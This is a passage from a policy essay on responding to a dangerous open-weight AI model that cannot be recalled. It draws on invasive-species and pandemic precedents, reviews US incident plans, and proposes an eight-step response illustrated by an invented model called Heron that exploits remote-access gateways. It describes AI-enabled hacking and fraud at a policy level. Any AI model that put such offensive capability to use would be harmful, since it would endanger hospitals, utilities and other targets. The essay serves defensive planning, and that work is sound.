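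Fraud can be easier to defend against, because the criminal usually has to get the victim to do something. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes messages tailored to each victim from stolen or public data, and phone calls in an imitated voice. A company could require employees to ring back on a number they already have before they transfer money, so that they don't need to tell whether the voice was real. It could also train staff to recognise fake messages and calls, but the training will get less useful as the imitations improve.

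A firm can adopt such a rule in a day, and banks can hold unusual payments for a few hours. Private individuals remain more exposed because they have no finance department to check requests, and a frightened grandparent may not think to call back when a familiar voice is crying on the phone. Verizon reports a 40% rise in the success of deception through mobile phones.

False images and videos are harder to deal with, because they can do harm without persuading the person they show to do anything. Labels and watermarks on AI-generated images help little, because users of open models can leave them out. Marking genuine material is more reliable. A camera can attach a digital signature when it takes a picture, and editing software can record later changes. A newspaper could then check that a photograph came from its own photographer's camera.

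Signing genuine pictures will take years to spread through cameras, editing programs and social media sites. Until most genuine pictures carry signatures, a picture without one could be fake or just old. In the meantime, politicians can also dismiss real evidence as fake, which Bernardi and colleagues call the "liar's dividend". Signatures on genuine recordings would help with this too.

In extreme cases, a government can rerun an election if there is strong evidence of manipulation. Bernardi and colleagues cite reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. Some remedy of this kind is necessary because a false video published the night before polling day leaves no time for correction. But reruns are expensive, and the side that expects to lose could use the threat of one against its opponents.

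Sexual images made from a real person's photograph are the clearest example of a harm that labels cannot prevent, because the images humiliate the victim even if everyone who sees them knows they are fake. Websites can remove them within hours and police can prosecute the people who make them, but private copies remain. The victim cannot recall those copies, much as a developer cannot recall leaked weights, but the victim did nothing to cause the problem.

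### Whether open models help defenders more

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need these models as much as attackers do. Tse and colleagues write that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines to find flaws and respond to incidents, without depending on a few closed providers. Hugging Face did this with GLM 5.2 after an intrusion into its own systems. A provider also cannot withdraw an open model in the middle of an emergency, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw its hosted models in June 2026.

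Price strengthens the argument. In AISI's tests, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. On short tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might never pay the higher price to check it for flaws, but could afford the lower one.

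Attackers pay the same low prices, however, and have less to do once they find a flaw. An attacker can use it the same day, while a defender has to confirm it, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and wait for thousands of organisations to install it. If an open model lets both sides find flaws ten times as fast, the attacker gets most of the benefit immediately, while the defender faces a backlog of patches. Reports can also pile up before anyone starts on a patch. The Center for Internet Security links the closure of two programmes for reporting software flaws to more reports than people could handle. One of the programmes covered cURL, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use.

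De Gregorio lists ways AI could speed up the defender's remaining work, such as automatically sorting alerts and isolating infected machines. But attackers can design malware to fool these tools, and too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who check them. The tools may still be good enough to matter, especially if models can also write and test patches reliably, which would ease the main bottleneck.

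In the long run, defenders have the advantage. Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker, and a program contains a limited number of flaws. If its maker searches each new version thoroughly before release, attackers with the same model should find fewer and fewer. The danger is greatest during the transition, before decades of old software have been searched this way. This is a reason to give defenders a strong model before publishing its weights, but not a reason to withhold the weights permanently.

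How much open weights help defenders also depends on the hazard. They probably help less in biology than in computing, because a model can help design a vaccine but people still have to run the clinical trial and manufacture the doses. The most useful protections against fraud are rules about payments, which don't require a model.

Many who argue for open models stand to gain from them. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, releases open-weight models. Nvidia, which joined other companies in opposing broad restrictions, sells the chips that run them. Closed developers have the opposite interest, since they can charge defenders for access to models that nobody can download. Security companies benefit when their customers are worried. None of this makes the arguments wrong, and AISI, which sells nothing, also accepts that open models bring real benefits. But claims about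 how much a particular release will help defenders need evidence from defenders.

Tse and colleagues argue that open release lowers the overall risk, but only if defences improve and spread faster than the models become more capable and attackers get hold of them. Judging by the patching figures, defenders are not meeting that condition for hacking. They could meet it for some targets, such as browsers that update themselves, and miss it badly for others, such as hospital equipment.

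Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 began and ended in August 2026, so the company's security partners had a head start of at most 31 days. Organisations typically take 43 days to install a patch once they know they need it. If a developer wants its partners' discoveries to protect users, it has to base the release date on how quickly patches reach them, which may be long after it finishes its own safety tests.

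## A response plan without a recovery phase

People who fight invasive species and epidemics also deal with things that multiply and may become impossible to remove. They have had to work out when to stop trying to remove them and what to do instead, and some of their methods would suit an incident involving model weights.

### When weeds and mites are past removing

In a chapter of *Turning the Tide*, edited by Veitch and Clout (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of harmful plants that California's agriculture department had targeted for eradication since 1972. The department counted an infestation as eradicated after staff found none of the plants there for three years in a row.

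| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Average work on each project still under way (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 17,194 |
| More than 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 42,751 |

The department eradicated 13 of the 15 smallest infestations and none of the four largest. The four largest had already cost about $4.1 million each, at the researchers' estimate of $96 per hour. Some unfinished projects may have succeeded later, so eradication may have been easier than the table suggests. But even in the three successes above 100 hectares, the department had to treat less than one hectare each, because only a few plants were scattered across a wide area.

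Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that eradicating an infestation of more than 1,000 hectares is unlikely with realistic resources. They still recommended fighting the most harmful of these infestations, at least to shrink and contain them. One of their examples is witchweed, a parasitic plant. Over 45 years, a programme in North and South Carolina reduced the infested area from 20,000 square kilometres to 28, at a cost of more than $250 million.

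For model weights, the number of holders corresponds to the area infested, but the comparison is limited. Weights can spread faster than plants, which usually take a season, and people are more likely to hide them. A farmer can use a cleared field again even if witchweed survives elsewhere, but any surviving copy of a model keeps all its abilities. A single hostile holder whom nobody can find may therefore be equivalent to a 1,000-hectare infestation.

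Australian governments and industries began trying to eradicate varroa, a mite that kills honeybee colonies, in June 2022. They gave up on 19 September 2023, when a group of their chief executives, advised by a technical committee, confirmed that eradication was no longer feasible (Department of Agriculture's *Varroa destructor* (2023)). The group approved a replacement plan nearly five months later, and the state of New South Wales relied on an interim strategy in the meantime.

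Under the National Management Group's 24-month *National varroa mite response plan* (2024), officials expect the mite to spread across the country and try to slow it so that beekeepers have time to prepare. More than 70% of the budget goes to training and support, including up to 32 officers who work directly with beekeepers. A dangerous public model would require a similar response, except that beekeepers are easy to identify and mostly want the help. A criminal with a model would also look for the worst-protected hospital, while mites don't look for the worst-protected hives.

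### When the UK stopped containing swine flu

Health staff detected the first UK cases of the 2009 influenza pandemic on 27 April. They tested suspected patients, traced the people those patients had met, gave them antiviral drugs as a precaution and advised affected schools to close. On 6 May, as Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, recounts, ministers agreed to continue these containment measures until at least one of three conditions applied:

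1. There was clear evidence that the virus was spreading steadily in the community.
2. There was robust evidence that the disease was no worse than seasonal flu.
3. The number of confirmed cases was overwhelming health services.

Ministers announced the end of containment on 2 July. By then the virus was spreading steadily in several areas, and the work of tracing contacts and handing out preventive drugs was straining local services. Doctors began diagnosing patients by their symptoms, and staff stopped tracing contacts. The country had 7,447 laboratory-confirmed cases that day, according to The Independent's *Swine flu could hit 'over 100,000 cases per day'* (2009).

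Several people told Hine, who led the independent review, that containment had lasted too long. The first condition caused much of the trouble, because nobody had defined steady spread clearly enough and the staff who had to gather evidence of it were already under pressure. Smaller changes were slow too. On 19 May, the Health Protection Agency advised giving preventive drugs to fewer schoolchildren, but ministers did not agree until 10 June.

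Nobody involved expected containment to stop the virus, but it may have slowed the early spread, and it let scientists study the first few hundred patients to learn who was most at risk. Responders would learn much less from the first few hundred downloads of a model, because someone planning an attack has a strong reason to keep quiet, while a sick person often sees a doctor. Influenza outbreaks fade as people recover and become immune, but a model file can remain dangerous for as long as its targets are vulnerable.

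These cases suggest that responders should agree, before an incident, on an easily checked trigger for switching. For weights, they should switch as soon as they cannot name every holder, or know of a holder whom nobody can compel to delete the file. They shouldn't have to prove first that the weights are spreading, because that could take longer than the spreading itself.

A published model would meet this trigger on the first day, but a theft by one known group might not meet it for a while. Switching would not have to end the search for the thieves. In 2009, containment and treatment competed for the same health workers, but a police search for stolen weights need not delay the warnings.

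### Existing plans and reporting duties

The main US plan for a large cyber emergency is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for updating it. CISA (2024) released a draft update that December and took comments until 14 February 2025. Matthews mentions no later version in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a Newsweek article from late 2026, so the draft has probably not become final.

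Under the draft, a special group would coordinate the federal response to a major incident. The FBI would lead the investigation, and CISA would give technical help to affected organisations. Officials would rate the incident from level zero, for an insignificant or unconfirmed event, to level five, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives.

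These arrangements could work well after someone had used a leaked model to attack a power company. It is less clear that they would start when a tester discovered that a published model was dangerous, because nobody would have attacked anything yet. In its draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), CISA promises additional planning documents for more specific problems, and a dangerous public model would be a good subject for one.

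It is also uncertain who would be in charge. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the task force does not include CISA. Experts told him that without CISA, it could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators, who would have to do much of the protecting.

The newest federal guidance on AI incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents in which AI agents, models that can act through software tools, do something significant that nobody instructed them to do. In the recovery stage, the developer checks and strengthens containment before letting the agents resume, which is possible only if the developer still controls them. If a criminal told a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the attack would fall outside the guidance's definition of an incident,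 because the model would be following instructions.

Some of the practices would still be useful for public weights. Developers should run drills, agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, give outsiders a way to report problems, and record near misses. CISA's earlier AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, from January 2025, is mainly a guide to sharing information voluntarily.

California goes further with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But as enacted, the law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A better rule would set the deadline from the day the developer discovers the theft, so that a warning could go out before anyone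 is hurt.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers prepare emergency response plans and that the industry share early warnings. For a model that proves unacceptably dangerous after release, they propose "ecosystem-level responses" that include access controls on hosting platforms. They do not specify who should act first or when the response should end.

### The plan, step by step

The following plan combines NIST's steps, the practices described above, and the measures still available once weights cannot be recalled. It is not an official procedure. A national cyber agency would lead it, because a developer has no authority over hospitals or hosting platforms and may be tempted to play down the danger.

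| Step | Who acts | Authority needed | Measure of success | NIST step it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge whether copies can still be contained | Developer and police | Warrants to search and seize | A decision within a day | Finding every affected machine |
| 2. Measure the worst-case capability | Government testers, helped by the developer | Access to the developer's tools and test results | A comparison with existing models within a week | Analysing the incident |
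| 3. Warn those who can protect targets | Lead agency | Permission to share confidential findings | Share of recipients who confirm that they have begun work | Starting recovery and briefing those involved (RC.RP-01) |
| 4. Limit hosting and computing power | Platforms, companies that run models, and companies that rent out chips | Their terms of service, with temporary legal orders if they refuse | Delay for people who don't already have a working copy | Containment (RS.MI-01) |
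| 5. Protect targets in order of harm and speed | Software makers and operators | Emergency money, and power to require fixes in critical services | Share of targets no longer exposed | Eradication (RS.MI-02) and ordering recovery actions (RC.RP-02) |
| 6. Watch derivatives | Government testers and platforms | Permission to download and test public files | Days from a dangerous derivative's appearance to a new warning | Checking restored systems (RC.RP-05) |
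| 7. Compensate victims | A public fund | Legislation and a source of money | Time from claim to payment | Restoring services to normal (RC.RP-04) |
| 8. Stand down | An independent panel | Power to end temporary orders | An end date or a published reason for every renewal | Declaring the end of recovery (RC.RP-06) |

The lead agency should not wait for one step to finish before starting the next. If a tester finds a serious flaw in a hospital device, the device's maker should hear about it the same day, even if a full assessment of the model will take another week.

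In step 2, testers should check whether the model has the dangerous ability and estimate which attackers could use it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. If only the last group can use the ability, the agency has some time before misuse becomes common, unless somebody in that group shares an altered version of the model.

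The worst harm a model could cause may also differ from the harm it is likely to cause. Hine found that officials in 2009 had planned for a much deadlier virus and had trouble scaling down when most cases turned out to be mild. She recommended that ministers deliberately choose whether to prepare for the worst case or to prepare for the most likely case and watch events closely. For a dangerous model, the agency could use the worst case to decide whom to warn, since a warning takes few resources, and the most likely case to decide how severely to restrict lawful users.

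Step 7 is the least developed part of the plan. The law has not settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model to cause harm, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, and victims could spend years in court. They would also struggle to prove which model an attacker had used. A fund could instead pay every victim of a given kind of attack during a set period. Some of the money would go to people whose attackers had used another model or none at all, but the agency would hear about more attacks because victims would have a reason to report them.

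Someone would have to pay into the fund before an incident. Australia's governments and farm industries already had a legally binding agreement on sharing costs when varroa arrived. Governments and AI developers could negotiate a similar agreement, with larger contributions for riskier models. A flat fee would fall too heavily on universities and small companies that publish harmless models.

A long response also exhausts the people running it. British officials were still meeting about the pandemic in February 2010, about ten months after their first meeting, and Hine found that this had put significant pressure on certain individuals. A response to a dangerous model could last longer, so every important role needs a deputy from the start.

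### An invented case

In this fictional example, a company publishes Heron, a model with a trillion parameters. After fourteen days and 200,000 downloads, an outside tester reports that a fine-tuned copy can find and exploit flaws in remote-access gateways, the devices staff use to log in to a workplace network from home.

**Day 14.** The company and the lead agency settle the first step within an hour. Even if only one download in a hundred left a lasting copy, 2,000 copies exist, and nobody can name all the holders. That afternoon the agency phones the three companies that make most gateways and describes the flaws the tester found, without naming the model.

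**Days 15 to 18.** Government testers repeat the experiment. The fine-tuned Heron breaks into a test gateway in 30 of 100 attempts, compared with two for the best earlier open model. A skilled developer could do the fine-tuning in a weekend. At 4 bits per parameter, Heron takes up 500 gigabytes, so an attacker needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Seven chips cost about $670 a day at $4 per chip per hour.

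The agency would like the hosting platforms to remove Heron at once, but thousands of users would notice and ask why, which could start a race to find the flaws before anyone can fix them. The gateway makers expect to have patches ready on day 20. If downloads continue at the same average rate, people will download the file about 86,000 more times between day 14 and day 20, though most people who were looking for the model could already have found it.

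The agency therefore waits, and meanwhile asks companies that run Heron for customers to refuse requests to attack gateways. Waiting would have been a worse choice if the makers had needed two months, because many more people would have obtained the model and attackers might well have found the flaws anyway.

On day 20, the makers publish their patches. Platforms take down Heron and its known derivatives the same hour, companies that run it limit access to customers they have checked, and chip-rental firms begin to verify anyone renting seven or more chips. The agency publishes a warning with instructions for operators but no details of the attack. Attackers can now study the patches, so speed matters a great deal.

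Many small operators cannot install a patch without help, and the agency has only one emergency team. It estimates how long each group of operators will take and how much harm to expect, in arbitrary units, for each day the group stays exposed:

| Job | Days needed | Expected harm per day until finished |
|---|---|---|
| Replace hospitals' old gateways | 20 | 10 |
| Patch water companies' gateways | 3 | 6 |
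| Patch town councils' gateways | 1 | 1 |

If one team does the jobs in sequence, it can minimise the total harm by dividing each job's daily harm by the days needed and starting with the highest result. Suppose the hospitals suffer 10 units of harm a day and need 20 days of work, the water companies suffer 6 and need 3 days, and the councils suffer 1 and need one day. The water companies then come first, followed by the councils and the hospitals, and the total harm is (6 × 3) + (1 × 4) + (10 × 24) = 262. The more obvious order, which starts where the daily harm is greatest, gives (10 × 20) + (6 × 23) + (1 × 24) = 362. Putting the water companies before the hospitals leaves the hospitals exposed for three more days, which adds 30 units of harm, while the reverse order would leave the water companies exposed for 20 more days and add 120.

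Few officials would want to explain why hospitals came last, and a temporary measure may make that unnecessary. If the team can disconnect the hospitals' gateways from the internet in two days and replace them later, the hospitals go first and the total falls to (10 × 2) + (6 × 5) + (1 × 6) = 56. Hospital staff would lose remote access for a few weeks, which would also do some harm. The estimates will be rough, but the advantage of a quick temporary measure is large enough to remain even if they are considerably wrong.

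On day 45, testers find a derivative of Heron, trained on the new patches, that can break into a fourth company's gateways. The agency returns to step 3 for that company's customers. It will probably have to do this several times, because people who have copies of Heron can still improve them after the takedown.

The plan cannot help anyone criminals attacked during the first 14 days. A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so operators also have to search their networks. If they find an intruder, they can follow NIST's full cycle on their own machines, including eradication and recovery.

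### Standing down

California's weed staff could end a project after three years without finding a plant. Responders have no comparable test for a model, since they can't search every disk, so they have to judge the remaining risk instead. They could end the emergency response when all of the following are true:

1. Operators have protected nearly every target where an attack could kill people.
2. Attacks of the relevant kind have stayed at or below their earlier rate for three months.
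3. A new worst-case test, using the best available derivatives and tools, reveals no further dangerous ability.

The second criterion avoids the need to prove which model attackers used, but it can create false confidence. If monitoring finds no successful attacks in a random sample of *n* independent targets, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For example, if 600 monitored organisations report no break-ins through their gateways in a month, the monthly rate could still be 0.5%, or 100 break-ins among 20,000 similar organisations. The agency should therefore monitor a large sample and set the tolerable rate before it sees the results.

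A response can end in stages. The telephone and online service that gave antiviral drugs to flu patients in England opened on 23 July 2009 and closed on 11 February 2010, but the drugs remained available from the national stockpile until 1 April. Similarly, the agency could close its Heron emergency team months before it stopped testing derivatives. It should also be willing to restart the response if a later test shows a new danger.

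Limits on hosting and computing power may need to end before the rest of the response. Once equally capable models are widely available, restricting Heron inconveniences its lawful users and hardly slows anyone else. The targets would still need protection, perhaps more than before.

### Three objections to the plan

A plan for living with a dangerous model may make people less determined to prevent its release. In *The best laid plans*, Cole addressed a similar worry in 2009, explaining that the UK's move from containment to treatment was a planned stage and not a sign of failure. Experts on invasive species often have to accept that a pest is permanent, but they still put prevention first. Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that keeping new weeds out and detecting them early would be the most profitable investment.

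This comparison is only partly reassuring, because weeds usually arrive by accident and nobody profits from letting them in. A developer profits from releasing a model, and could cite a national response plan as a reason to take more risk. Contributions to the compensation fund would reduce that temptation if they rose with the danger of the model. The agency should also publish realistic results from its drills. An exercise like the Heron case, with two weeks of undetected attacks and months of emergency work, is a better argument for testing before release than for relaxing afterwards.

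Attackers can also learn about the danger from a public warning. Suppose a warning multiplies the number of attempted attacks by *k*, and a share *v* of the targets remains exposed afterwards. If attackers choose targets at random, the warning reduces harm only when *k* × *v* is less than 1. On day 14, every gateway is exposed, so a warning that tripled the attempts would triple the harm. After the patch, if three-quarters of operators act quickly, *k* × *v* is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and harm falls by a quarter.

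In practice, the benefit might be smaller or disappear, because attackers can scan the internet for gateways that still lack the patch. This is a good reason to tell software makers first, give operators instructions instead of technical details, and help the slowest operators in person. It doesn't justify permanent secrecy, because some attackers will discover the ability themselves, and operators won't disconnect an important device without knowing why. The agency should decide at the start when to issue the public warning, and issue it sooner if attacks begin.

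The hardest objection to answer is that emergency powers may outlast the emergency. Copies of Heron will exist for decades, so officials could always say that the danger remains. Identity checks introduced to slow criminals could become routine monitoring of researchers, and an agency with new power to take down models may find other uses for it. The 2009 pandemic shows that measures can last too long even when nobody is abusing them.

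Fixed end dates for restrictions would help. New South Wales planned to lift its varroa zones, which restrict the movement of hives, within 12 months of creating them, even though the mite would still be there. Orders against a model could expire after 90 days unless a panel independent of the lead agency renewed them. The panel should require evidence that each restriction still works, because there will always be proof that the model is dangerous. If the agency cannot show that checking who rents chips has slowed any attacker, the checks should end, even if Heron can still break into gateways.
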